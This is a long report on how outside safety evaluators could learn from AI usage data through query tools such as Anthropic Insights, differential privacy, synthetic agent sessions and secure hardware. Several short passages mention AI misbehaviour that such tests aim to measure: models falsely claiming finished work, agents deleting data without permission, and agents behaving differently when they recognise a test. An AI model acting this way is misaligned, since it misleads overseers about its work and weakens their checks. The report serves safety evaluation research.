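Privacy is a smaller obstacle when the sessions come from a developer's own staff. OpenAI built its most realistic agent simulation from its employees' sessions. Employees have privacy rights too, and their sessions may include other people's emails. But OpenAI can tell its staff about the sharing in advance, leave out sessions from teams such as human resources, and change any exposed passwords. The remaining risk is mostly commercial, because the sessions could reveal unreleased models, research plans and weaknesses in the company's systems. A confidentiality agreement can address much of that risk, as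 it does when other outside specialists see a company's secrets. A developer that refuses access to these sessions should therefore give commercial confidentiality as its main reason.

An evaluator could use logs of OpenAI staff sessions to check whether the simulation works and whether the monitor grades fairly, but not to estimate how often customers' sessions go wrong, because staff use Codex very differently from customers.

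Privacy is also a weak objection where users have agreed to research use. WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published, and a developer could offer a separate setting for sharing sessions with named evaluators under stricter conditions. Volunteers would differ from other users, and they could not consent on behalf of their employers or the people whose emails the agent reads. The developer could exclude sessions with connected mailboxes or company accounts, but this would remove some of the most dangerous sessions. To measure the remaining bias, it could run the same graders on volunteers' sessions and on all sessions, then publish both rates.

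### The developers' reply and the privacy advocates

OpenAI argues that there are less intrusive options than handing over whole logs. It offered the Times targeted searches and a high-level classification of how people had used ChatGPT in the sample. The classification would be more useful to a safety evaluator than it was to the Times, because an evaluator could use it to help correct the mix of sessions in a test suite. OpenAI also argues that it is among the world's most targeted organisations and would have to give third parties data it has spent heavily to protect.

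Some critics accept the privacy concern but doubt that OpenAI is sincere about it. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data," Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. OpenAI uses private conversations for its own safety forecasts, so it evidently thinks some secondary uses are justified. Its position is more consistent if it objects to sharing the data with new recipients, since each one adds a place where the data could leak.

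Other critics oppose wider sharing regardless of the developer's motives. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on the technology site Techdirt, argued that nobody had asked or notified the users, that anonymisation would not protect them, and that OpenAI's offer of a targeted set of chats was preferable. Sharing logs for safety purposes doesn't resolve this objection, since users who confided in a chatbot may mind a stranger reading the conversation even for a good reason.

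Kriger's remedy, keeping less data for less time, would also limit what evaluators could see. A rule that made developers store agent sessions for safety testing would create a larger archive that hackers and litigants could target, much as chats that users thought they had deleted were kept under the 2025 preservation order. Privacy advocates and evaluators can agree more easily on methods that let evaluators answer a question without anyone outside the developer reading the sessions.

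Developers may come to need such methods too. OpenAI says it is working on encryption that would hide ChatGPT messages even from its own staff, with automated systems looking for safety problems and a small team reviewing only the most serious cases. Depending on how the encryption is built, OpenAI might no longer be able to replay those conversations with a new model.

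## What happened when outside researchers could query usage data?

In 2026 Anthropic tried answering outsiders' questions about how people use Claude without showing them any sessions. Three research groups wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them over private conversations and sent back counts and short descriptions. It announced the results on 26 August in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The same tool could supply several of the statistics that builders of safety tests lack, though none of the groups set out to make those tests more realistic.

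### How Anthropic Insights works

The tool is Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, and *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes its design. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, called facets, and Claude answers them for every conversation in a sample, though ordinary software can handle some facets, such as the number of user messages. Some questions have a list of permitted answers or a numerical scale, and the tool counts the answers. Others ask for a sentence, such as what the user wanted to do. Software converts each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups sentences with similar numbers into clusters. Claude writes a title and a short description for each cluster.

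Take the programmer with the failing billing test. Claude might answer that the user wanted to repair an automated test, and that sentence would join many similar ones in a cluster about debugging. The company's name, the database password and the customer's complaint should all disappear along the way. Anthropic relies on four safeguards for this:

- Claude's instructions tell it to leave private details out of its answers.
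- The tool drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
- Claude gets the same privacy instruction again when it describes a cluster.
- A model then checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

These safeguards come with no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues say that guarantees such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result, are difficult to apply to free text, so they tested the tool instead. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final clusters. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, the tool assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

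Outside researchers got only a restricted version of the tool. Anthropic's safety staff use a version with no minimum cluster size and no final privacy check, and a small number of authorised employees can trace its results to accounts and read flagged conversations. When Claude gained the ability to operate a computer desktop in October 2024, Anthropic ran the staff version on a large sample of desktop sessions to look for harms it hadn't anticipated.

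### The terms of the pilot

The partners were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR. Anthropic already had relationships with all three. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), work began in February. Each group proposed questions, and Anthropic's staff helped phrase them so the tool could run them.

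The groups then tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check Claude's answers. After a final round of revisions, Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the questions, and Anthropic ran them on its own data. Its staff read every cluster before sharing the results.

| Group | Sample | Subject | Clusters redacted or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
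|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people feel while using Claude | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

All the conversations came from April and May 2026 and from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. For Claude Code, it also left out consumers who had not allowed it to train on their data. METR's sample contains real agent sessions, but probably few from companies whose agents have access to large production systems.

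The contracts let Anthropic review the research for four things: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic read their drafts and asked the groups to correct some of their descriptions of the tool. It also paid for the runs and released the outputs each group received, so other researchers can reanalyse them.

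The redactions are a problem for safety research even though they cover a small share of conversations, because a rare failure could occur mostly in the conversations that Anthropic removed. Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters that described misuse and withheld only details of how users got around its safeguards. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford paper by Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), reports a broader redaction, in which Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies. All the paper's statistics cover the remaining conversations. Removing 4%, for example, would exclude 4,000 of every 100,000 conversations, while the most common misbehaviour that OpenAI tracked in GPT-5.4 occurred in just over 300 per 100,000 replies.

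### What the groups found

The Stanford group studied 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May. For one question, Claude sorted tasks into four tiers by how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much harm an error could do. Of the conversations with a task to assess, 44% had tasks rated "consequential" and 12% had tasks rated "high stakes", such as a regulatory filing or a contract.

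Anthropic's summary says that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, but that figure excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task to assess. Consequential tasks appeared in about 37% of all conversations, and high-stakes tasks in about 7.9%. When asked a separate yes-or-no question, Claude identified high-stakes tasks in 7.8% of conversations. The similar results suggest that Claude applied the definition consistently, but they don't show that it was right, because the same mistakes could affect both answers.

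Some of the results would help anyone building a chat test. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns in the lowest tier and 12.4 in the highest, so a test suite with conversations of equal length would make the serious ones too short or the trivial ones too long. About half of all conversations contained friction, such as an unclear request or a wrong answer. In 79% of those, the user tried to fix the problem, for example by supplying missing text, correcting Claude or rewording the request. Some users responded to a refusal by claiming urgency or authority. A simulated user who accepts every answer or gives up after the first bad one would not behave like most of these users.

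Shao and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to agents, because their sample excludes Claude Code and Claude Cowork. The Oxford group's early results also concern chats. Users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, and to be more positive when it was warm. These are correlations, so Claude may have been responding to the user's mood.

METR, which had the agent data, asked Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compared the estimate with the time the task actually took. Anthropic chose a sampling window that spanned a model release, and METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save more time. Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers.

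METR (2026) had already tried this approach on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff, and estimated that they worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code. METR could read those transcripts, but in the pilot it saw only the query tool's output. Of the three partners, only METR tests models for dangerous capabilities, and it used its questions to study productivity. The pilot therefore provides no direct evidence on whether such queries would make a safety test more accurate.

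### The privacy audit

Before publishing the data, Anthropic wrote a threat model, a statement of the harms it wanted to prevent and the kind of attacker it expected. It judged each release against the three European tests of anonymity. The attacker was a competent outsider with the published data, full knowledge of the method, public records and the most capable AI models. Four outcomes counted as harm:

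- linking a named person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about the members of a small, recognisable group
- linking an organisation to a non-public activity, such as an unannounced product

An attack could succeed without identifying a specific individual. Anthropic says that narrowing a cluster to twenty real people would be much worse if those people had asked about ending a relationship than if they liked swimming.

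Anthropic gave the threat model and the clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 in Claude credits and an offer of more. In two weeks, the lab identified no users and found no violation of the threat model. But it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description still contained distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic didn't count this as a violation, since many unrelated people use the project and the link exposed none of them.

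This kind of leak is probably more common with agents than with chats, because every session run through the same harness can contain the same instructions. Anthropic plans to change how Claude writes the descriptions, run the lab's linking method on future releases, and substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. The higher minimum would protect users better but hide more of the rare events that safety evaluators want to count.

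The audit is good evidence that someone working only from the published clusters would have trouble identifying users, but much weaker evidence about attackers who plant their own conversations. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of the tool and tried to extract details from invented medical chats. They planted chats designed to join the target's cluster and make its description reveal the target's illness. With Claude models and 1,000 other chats in the sample, a version of the attack that guessed only when it had found an answer succeeded for about a quarter of targets. With 100,000 chats, it succeeded for about 2%, and every guess was correct.

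Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it announces the sampling window only after a study and the planted chats would have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a partner researcher or an acquaintance could know the study's design in advance.

Random sampling seems the stronger defence. Suppose Anthropic samples one conversation in 100, and the attacker needs 49 planted chats in the sample. The attacker would have to plant about 4,900, and the target's conversation would still be missing from the sample 99 times out of 100. This protection would disappear if Anthropic chose to analyse every conversation.

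### How to recover a hidden count

Anthropic also warns that readers can sometimes work out a suppressed count by subtraction, as in the EDPB's salary example. Suppose the tool sorts a cluster of 100 conversations by the user's level of frustration and reports that 70% are low and 29% are medium. It hides the high category for being below the minimum size, but readers can infer that the one remaining conversation was high.

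The subtraction works only if every conversation falls into one of the categories and only one count is missing. If the tool had hidden the medium category too, a reader would know only that the medium and high categories together contained 30 conversations. Rounding can also make the result less precise. In a cluster of 10,000, if percentages are rounded to whole numbers, the missing category could contain anywhere from zero to about 200 conversations.

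Anthropic doesn't treat a recovered count as a privacy harm unless it leads to one of the four harms above. The same subtraction could help an evaluator. If the tool reported how many sessions had no irreversible action and how many had one, but hid the count for the rare sessions with several, the evaluator could find it by subtracting the other two counts from the total. To prevent this, the developer would have to hide a second category or round the figures more coarsely, which would make the table less useful for calibrating a test.

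### How far to trust the counts

Anthropic advises against using the open-ended clusters to make strong claims about how often harms occur. If asked what Claude did wrong, Claude will find something in almost every conversation, however minor. The instructions for describing clusters slightly favour descriptions of harmful behaviour, so a cluster's title can sound worse than most of its contents. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

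The Stanford paper attributes 8.3% of friction to hallucination, and friction occurred in about half of all conversations. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 4%, but that result isn't comparable with the hallucination rate in a test, because the 8.3% comes from clusters of open-ended answers and doesn't count hallucinations that the user never noticed.

To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends categorical questions, which have a fixed list of answers, including one for "nothing notable". The clusters can then help explain what each category contains. Categorical answers can also be wrong. The 94% accuracy in the Clio paper applies to conversation topics, and Anthropic says nobody validated questions about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotions in that study.

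Shao and colleagues tested each of their questions on ten WildChat conversations. Claude's answers initially matched the researchers' only 56% of the time, so the researchers rewrote the questions until all the answers matched. Ten matches out of ten is weak evidence, since a question with a 26% error rate would pass this test about one time in 20. The true error rate could be higher, because the researchers adjusted the wording to fit those ten conversations.

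WildChat contains more casual and creative writing than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic says that some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude. Nobody could read the underlying conversations to find the mistakes. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had made the clusters misleading.

Anthropic's own researchers can revise a question many times over several weeks. In their study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, they could also check some of Claude's labels against automatic telemetry, which outside researchers could not do. Those labels matched the telemetry more than 90% of the time.

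A question that correctly flags 90% of the sessions it should, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, can be accurate enough for a common event but useless for a rare one.

| Real share of sessions | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 0.8% | 18.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | about 1% | about 1.1% |

The reported share of the common event is close to the truth, but the share of the rare one is 11 times too high. To correct this, an evaluator needs the two error rates, which someone must estimate by reading a sample of sessions. Anthropic's staff could do that under their existing privacy rules and publish the error rates without releasing any sessions.

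The rates of very rare events are also hard to estimate, even with perfect labels. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and found requests that broke the company's election policies in about 0.002% of them, or five conversations at most. If there were five, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the reported rate to more than double it, through chance alone.

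Outside researchers might never see a count that small. Anthropic hasn't said what minimum count it used in the pilot, but Annamalai and colleagues set theirs at 50 conversations. In a sample of 250,000, that would hide anything rarer than 20 in 100,000. Hateful replies would be visible at the rate OpenAI measured in GPT-5.4 (39 per 100,000), but extremism (4.6 per 100,000) would be hidden.

### Which realism questions the tool could answer now

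The tool is best suited to correcting a test suite's mix of sessions. The table lists some questions that an evaluator could investigate using Claude Code data without major changes to the method.

| Question | How the tool could answer it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| How common is each kind of work? | Fixed list of categories | Consumer users only |
| How many requests does a session contain? | Count by software | Consumer users only |
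| How often do tool calls fail? | Count of recorded errors | Tools report errors in different ways |
| Why do users interrupt the agent? | Fixed list of reasons | Claude must infer the user's motive |
| How many sessions include an irreversible action? | Yes or no | False alarms may outnumber real cases |
| How many have live credentials in reach? | Yes or no | A key may be in a file the agent never opened |

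The Stanford study nearly answered the question about irreversible actions, at least for chats. It instructed Claude to judge how reversible each task was before choosing a tier, but the tool recorded only the tier. A separate question about reversibility would have given the share of irreversible tasks directly.

Test builders also need to know how often conditions occur together, such as an agent having both automatic approval and live credentials. The Stanford data includes tables for each pair of questions but not for combinations of three or more. An evaluator could instead write a single question with eight possible answers, one for each combination of permission mode, credentials and irreversible actions. Pairing it with Anthropic's nine kinds of work would give the 72-cell table proposed earlier. Claude would probably make more mistakes on such a complicated question, and Anthropic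 would have to include permission settings in the records that Claude reads.

As with OpenAI's classifier for Codex tasks, evaluators could ask the same questions about their own test transcripts. The comparison works with imperfect labels as long as they err in roughly the same way on real sessions and tests. Shao and colleagues published their questions in full, so evaluators can already do this for chat tests.

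Query access may be most valuable for checking forecasts after a model's release. An outsider could predict from public data how often a new version of Claude will falsely claim to have finished its work, then ask Anthropic to run the same grading question on real conversations. Until now, only developers have been able to make this comparison. The method would work best for fairly common faults, and the evaluator would need to know how accurate the grader was on real conversations.

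The tool helps much less with the error within each kind of session. A cluster description might show that users often paste in half an error message or that a service often fails in a certain way, and a test builder could copy that pattern. But the privacy safeguards remove the details needed to rebuild a particular repository or the history of a three-hour session. The tool also analyses only past conversations, so it can't replay one with an unreleased model the way OpenAI does.

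### The cost, and what has followed

The pilot took about six months from the first meetings to publication, including roughly 60 days for the groups to analyse their results. Anthropic calls the process resource-intensive and slow by the standards of an AI lab. Computing was probably a small part of the expense. At the price in the Clio paper, a simple run on 250,000 conversations would cost about $122, and a run with many more questions would still cost little compared with months of work by researchers, lawyers and privacy staff.

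The delay matters because usage changes quickly, as the growth of Codex skills showed. An evaluator who received April's figures in late August could be working with a badly outdated mix of uses. Anthropic (2026) now samples some conversations every day for its Economic Index. If it ran a small set of approved safety questions on those conversations and published the counts each month, outsiders would get fresher figures and the lawyers would review the questions only once.

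The Stanford paper is public, but in early December 2026 Anthropic's post still listed the Oxford and METR papers as unfinished. Anthropic has invited other researchers to register their interest, and its research team's page, *Societal Impacts*, links to the released data. There is no sign yet of a second round, or of a study that includes business customers. METR has separately gained broader access through six staff members who now work inside Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

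## Could noisy statistics or synthetic sessions stand in for the logs?

Anthropic's query tool relies on Claude to leave out private details, and nobody can prove that Claude always will. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how a model behaves. The developer adds random noise to a statistic before publishing it, so the result barely depends on any one record. The same mathematics can protect synthetic sessions, which are artificial conversations or agent runs that statistically resemble real ones. Instead of releasing data, a developer could also run an evaluator's test on its own logs.

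### What noise does to a count

Take two sets of sessions, *D* and *D*′, that differ by a single session. A publishing method *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and some methods set it to zero. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, any published result is at most 2.7 times as likely with the session as without it. Someone who sees the result therefore learns little about whether the session was in the logs, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

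The Laplace mechanism is the simplest way to protect a count. It adds a random number that is usually close to zero, with larger values exponentially less likely. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε, where sensitivity is the most that one person's data can change the count. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale.

Suppose a developer finds 50 risky sessions and publishes the count with ε = 1. If each user can contribute only one session, the sensitivity is 1. If each can contribute up to 20, one person could account for 20 of the 50, so the sensitivity is 20.

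| Real count | Most sessions per user | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.4 | 3% |
| 50 | 20 | 28 | 57% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.03% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 28 | 0.6% |

In the second row, the noise adds or subtracts more than 60 about one time in 20, so the developer could publish 110 or a negative number. The same noise hardly affects a count of 5,000. It therefore distorts counts of rare events most, and those events include many of the failures that safety tests look for. At the rates OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, 100,000 replies would contain about 322 fabricated facts and 5 cases of extremism. Noise of 28 would add an error of about 9% to the first count and make the second meaningless.

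The developer could go back to adding the smaller amount of noise by counting one randomly chosen session per user. A company with millions of users would still have enough data without the other sessions, but the cap gives somebody who runs 20 sessions the same weight as somebody who runs one. Experienced Claude Code users turn on full automatic approval about twice as often as newcomers, so a capped table would probably understate how common it is across sessions.

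Each extra statistic also weakens the protection, because the ε values add up. If nine separate statistics share a total ε of 1 equally, the noise on each has a standard deviation of about 13, even with one session per user. At the same total ε, the 72-cell table proposed earlier needs noise with a standard deviation of only 1.4 in each cell, because each session falls into just one cell.

Noise this small can hide less information about rare categories than a minimum count does. If a sample of 250,000 replies contained about 12 cases of extremism, a minimum count of 50 would hide them, but noise of 1.4 would leave a usable estimate. But adding noise works only if the developer fixes the list of categories in advance. If a category comes from the data, listing it reveals that somebody's session belonged to it, so systems that discover categories have to drop the small ones.

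### Systems built for AI usage data

Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is designed to do roughly what Anthropic's tool does, with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. It finds its categories by grouping similar conversations into clusters, then adds noise to the clusters' centres and sizes and drops any cluster whose noisy size is too small. For each conversation Urania samples, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. A model then writes each cluster's summary from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversation. Annamalai and colleagues, who used planted chats to extract details from a copy of Anthropic's tool, explain that attackers can't reliably extract a single record from output with this kind of guarantee.

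The privacy guarantee makes the summaries much less detailed. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's summaries with those from a simplified copy of Anthropic's tool, using a public set of chatbot conversations. The total ε in the table is the sum of the ε values for the system's parts.

| Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters Urania produced fell from about 3,700 at the loosest privacy setting to 300 at the tightest. Between the two loosest settings, it lost 11% of its summaries but 36% of its topic coverage. The noise may therefore have removed certain kinds of conversation almost entirely, though the researchers couldn't tell which.

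A reader might not notice the loss. When a language model compared individual summaries, it preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. An evaluator who received 300 clear summaries could easily mistake them for a complete picture of how people use a product.

Google has since used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM...* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters and had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation. An evaluator could ask about irreversible actions in the same way. The total ε was at most 0.04, so including any one conversation could make any result at most about 4% more likely. Random sampling helps keep ε low because any given conversation will probably not be in the sample.

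This guarantee covers only a single conversation, though, and a person may have many. For someone with 100 conversations in the pool, the limit rises from 4% to a factor of about 55. Liu and colleagues call protecting all of a user's conversations an open problem. Noise also prevented Tucker-Ray and colleagues from precisely comparing the length and wording of prompts between categories, details that a test builder would want to copy.

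Neither study shows how often several conditions occur together across all sessions. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a published synthetic table. A model turns the analyst's questions into a list of attributes, such as the type of task and the requested format. The system then builds categories for each attribute, partly from the data and partly from a model's guesses about its contents. It takes noisy measurements of attribute combinations and generates artificial rows to match. Analysts can query these rows as often as they like without weakening the privacy guarantee.

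At ε = 1, an AI agent using only SHIP's table answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat correctly, compared with 6% using Urania's summaries. For questions that combined several attributes, SHIP's accuracy was 53%. This comparison favours SHIP because Chen and colleagues designed it for such questions, while Google designed Urania for open-ended exploration. The reference answers also used the same three-level category structure as SHIP.

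SHIP's accuracy only rose from 53% at ε = 5 to 59% at ε = 10 when the researchers loosened the privacy guarantee, so noise probably wasn't the main cause of the errors. Mistakes in choosing categories or sorting conversations into them are a likelier explanation, and a developer can't fix those by accepting less privacy. Rare categories can also drop out unless the model happens to predict them. It might predict that some agents delete production databases, but it is unlikely to predict a failure that nobody has thought of.

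### The Facebook precedent

Academics have worked for years with noisy data from a technology company. In 2020, Facebook and Social Science One, a group that arranges research partnerships with companies, released a vast table about links people saw on Facebook. *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020) describes counts broken down by month, country, age, gender and, in the US, political leaning. The noise protects individual actions, such as one click. The partners adopted differential privacy to comply with Facebook's interpretation of privacy law, according to Social Science One's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*.

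The noise made the data harder to use. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that it can weaken, exaggerate or even reverse a relationship. Their correction removes this bias but widens the margins of error. The noise hardly mattered for large totals. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), which tracked how political groups engaged with news sites, reports signals more than 100,000 times as large as the noise.

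In September 2021, Facebook admitted a much larger error, unrelated to noise. It had left out about half of its US users, those with no detectable political leaning, from data that researchers had been using for about two years. Business Insider's *Facebook admits it messed up again* (2021) quotes one researcher as saying "we shouldn't have trusted Facebook so much". Fabio Giglietto, an academic in Italy, caught the mistake, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). Engadget reports that the discovery came from a transparency report that Facebook had published in August.

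The table also had a larger distortion than the omission. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to their earlier study, compared the table with a representative sample of web users. Fake news made up 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in December 2018 in the sample, compared with about 10% in the original table and 7% in the corrected one. They attribute the remaining gap to a rule that limited the table to links with at least 100 public shares. Fake news met this threshold more often because it got more public shares per view.

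*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) reports that Facebook even applied noise to that rule, including a link if its public shares plus Laplace noise of scale 5 exceeded 100. Noise of that size could affect only links close to the cutoff, while the cutoff itself nearly tripled the apparent share of fake news.

A developer's table of agent sessions could go wrong in the same ways. If a faulty script left out every session that crashed, the privacy guarantee would still hold, but the failure rates would be wrong. A minimum cluster size could also distort the results, because risky sessions may be more varied than ordinary ones and so more likely to fall in clusters too small to publish.

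### How to make a synthetic session

Even an accurate table of statistics contains no files, requests or error messages for a test builder to use. Synthetic sessions could supply these, and there are three main ways to make them.

In private fine-tuning, the developer trains a language model on real sessions, limiting how much any one session can change the model and adding noise to each update. The trained model then generates new sessions. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, calls this the "workhorse" method and says it produces the best text if the developer has enough private data and computing power.

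Private prompting avoids training a model on the logs. In one version, software gives a model many real sessions as examples, then combines the model's predictions for the next word and adds noise. In another version, called private evolution, a model without access to the logs writes candidate sessions. Software matches each real session to the candidate it most resembles, counts the matches for each candidate, and adds noise to the counts. The model then writes variations on the candidates with the highest noisy counts.

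An outsider can use the third method, generation from published tables, without the developer's help. If the tables show that 17% of real sessions involve operating software, the evaluator asks a model to generate a set of synthetic tasks in which 17% do too. The synthetic sessions reveal nothing about users that the tables don't, but the model has to invent everything the tables leave out.

Recent experiments disagree about the quality of synthetic text. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) reports that its text, at ε = 1, was nearly as useful as the real private text for a later task. But one of its two datasets consisted of reviews of research papers, which are much simpler than agent sessions. *SynBench* (2025) tested generators with one to eight billion parameters and calls the problem unsolved. Quality fell further the less the private text resembled the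 generator's training data. This is a bad sign for agent logs, since internal code and the output of private services rarely appear in public text.

*SynBench* also warns that some good results may be inflated because the generator had already seen part of the supposedly private data in training. The formal guarantee doesn't cover that earlier exposure.

These studies' quality measures are only partly relevant to safety. *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (2025), for example, measures usefulness by training classifiers on synthetic text and testing them on real text, and measures similarity by comparing features such as wording and length. A safety evaluator needs to know whether an agent misbehaves as often in synthetic sessions as in real ones, which none of these studies measured. A developer could run the same agent and grader on both sets of sessions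 and publish the two misbehavior rates.

### What synthetic agent sessions lose

A synthetic agent session has to be consistent as well as plausible. Suppose a model writes a long version of the billing-code session, in which the agent deletes a configuration file at step 12 and tries to open it at step 90. If the model produces plausible text without keeping track of the deletion, it may show the file's contents. The agent under test would then continue from a history in which deleting a file has no effect.

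Running the agent with real tools avoids this problem, because real tools keep track of what the agent has changed and return genuine errors. But a freshly installed tool won't have the faults of a service that a company has been patching for ten years. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) generated user profiles to match population statistics, wrote a scenario for each, and had a simulated user talk to an agent that called real MCP tools. The paper studied what tool calls reveal about users, so it doesn't show how well such sessions predict misbehaviour.

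*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) generates the tools' responses as well. It alternates between a phone agent, which chooses an action, and an image model, which draws the next screen. These runs contain no real private information, so the researchers can publish them, but they say the data needs more cleaning before anyone trains on it. There is no working app behind the screens, so a message the agent deletes may reappear later.

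Tool errors should be easier to reproduce. If a developer published a noisy failure rate for each common tool, evaluators could make the tools in their sandboxes fail equally often. Rare tools would remain a problem. *SYNAPSE* (2026) studies how organisations could share their experience of using tools without sharing requests. Noisy counts determine how many synthetic requests its generator writes for each tool, and a tool that gets none is described only by its public documentation. *SYNAPSE* gives the example of clinics that look up lab results every day but almost never use an allergy registry. Its synthetic records are also single requests and omit the long series of actions that may follow.

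Long histories are probably the hardest to preserve. Chen and colleagues tried to recover the order of topics in multi-topic conversations. Even at ε = 10, SHIP produced too many short sequences and failed to recover the long ones. Individual topics could be common, but few conversations shared the same long sequence, and differential privacy hides whatever belongs to only one record. With ten tools, a run of 40 calls has 10⁴⁰ possible sequences, so almost every long agent session is unique.

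Fine-tuning might work better, because a model can learn which step tends to follow another without treating the whole sequence as one category. But each session can have only a limited influence on the model, so a three-hour run may contribute no more than a session containing only a brief greeting. No one appears to have measured how well this works for long agent sessions.

There is also no known test of whether models recognise privately generated agent sessions as artificial. In OpenAI's discriminator test, simulated tool responses rarely passed as real without records of real sessions and code, which suggests that models often would. Differential privacy limits how much detail from such records can appear in synthetic sessions. Synthetic sessions could therefore give a test suite the right mix of tasks while the agent still behaves as though it were in a test.

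### Running the evaluator's test on the developer's data

The evaluator can avoid these losses by having the test run where the data is held. Anthropic Insights already lets outsiders ask questions about past conversations. A fuller version would let them design a deployment simulation for an unreleased model.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a new model will delete something without permission. The evaluator writes the grader's instructions and a rule for choosing sessions, such as one million from the past month with no more than one per user. The developer replays the sessions with the new model, runs the grader and returns the number of flagged replies. If the grader flags 50, the estimated rate is 5 in 100,000. A count of 50 already has a standard deviation of about 7 from chance alone, so the developer could add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 and lose almost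 no accuracy.

The new model would work from real requests and histories, which neither statistical tables nor synthetic sessions can fully supply. For agents, the developer would still have to simulate the tools, but it could do this using its own records, which the evaluator wouldn't need to see.

However, the evaluator couldn't read the 50 flagged replies, and some or all of them might be false alarms. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 20,000 harmless replies would produce about 50 false alarms. As with Anthropic's query tool, the developer's staff could check a sample of replies and publish the grader's error rates. They should check the replies without knowing which ones the grader had flagged.

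The evaluator must also trust the developer to run the test as written, on the agreed sessions, and not to train the model on it beforehand. Secure hardware could replace some of that trust. A trusted execution environment, for example, is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory and can prove which software it is running. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that uses these environments. Users' devices encrypt their data before uploading it, and a key service unlocks the data only for approved software. The system records that software in a public log, so outsiders can verify that Google never sees the raw data and that only noisy results come out.

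Google already uses the system, but it would need several changes to run safety tests. Its public rules fix the privacy settings but can leave open the exact question a model answers about each record. For a safety test, the rules would also have to fix the grader's instructions, or the developer could quietly substitute an easier grader. The system runs models from Google's Gemma family with a lightweight program, and it doesn't yet support the specialised chips that large models need, though support is planned. Replaying long sessions with a frontier agent would be far more demanding.

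*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) proposes a design closer to what evaluators need. It runs generative models on several parties' private data inside secure hardware, limits what the output can reveal, and produces tamper-resistant evidence of what the model computed. In principle, an evaluator could supply a secret test and a developer could supply its secret logs without either seeing the other's material. This would also make it harder for the developer to train on the test.

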